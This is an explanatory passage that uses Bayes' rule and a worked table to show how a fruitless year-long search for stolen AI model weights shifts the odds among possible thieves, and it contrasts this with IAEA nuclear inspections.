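A search that finds nothing, like the empty public record, is reassuring only if it was likely to find a theft if one had occurred. Finding nothing can even increase suspicion of a particular thief.

Suppose a developer discovers that someone broke into the servers holding its weights but can't tell whether they took anything. It puts the chance of a theft at 50%, divided among three kinds of thief, and spends a year checking public services and download sites. It finds no match. With assumed chances that the search would have succeeded, Bayes' rule gives:

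| Explanation | Chance before the search | Chance the search would have found it | Chance after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 50% | – | 60% |
| State with internal-only use | 20% | 5% | 23% |
| Company | 20% | 30% | 17% |
| Ideological leaker | 10% | 90% | 1% |

Each figure in the last column is the earlier chance multiplied by the chance that the search would find nothing, divided by the sum of these products for all four explanations (0.84). For the state, that is 0.20 × 0.95 / 0.84, or about 23%.

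The chance that someone stole the weights has fallen from 50% to about 40%. But the chance that a foreign intelligence service has them has gone up slightly, because the search nearly ruled out a leaker but was unlikely to detect theft by a state.

Searching for longer may not help. If a state's model had an independent 5% chance of turning up each year, ten years of searching would have about a 40% chance of finding it. But if the model is on a closed network, every search of public services will fail for that same reason.

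Nuclear inspectors can learn much more from finding nothing. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency aims for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. It can aim that high because states that accept its safeguards let inspectors into their nuclear facilities, but no one has a comparable right to inspect a foreign ministry's servers for stolen weights.
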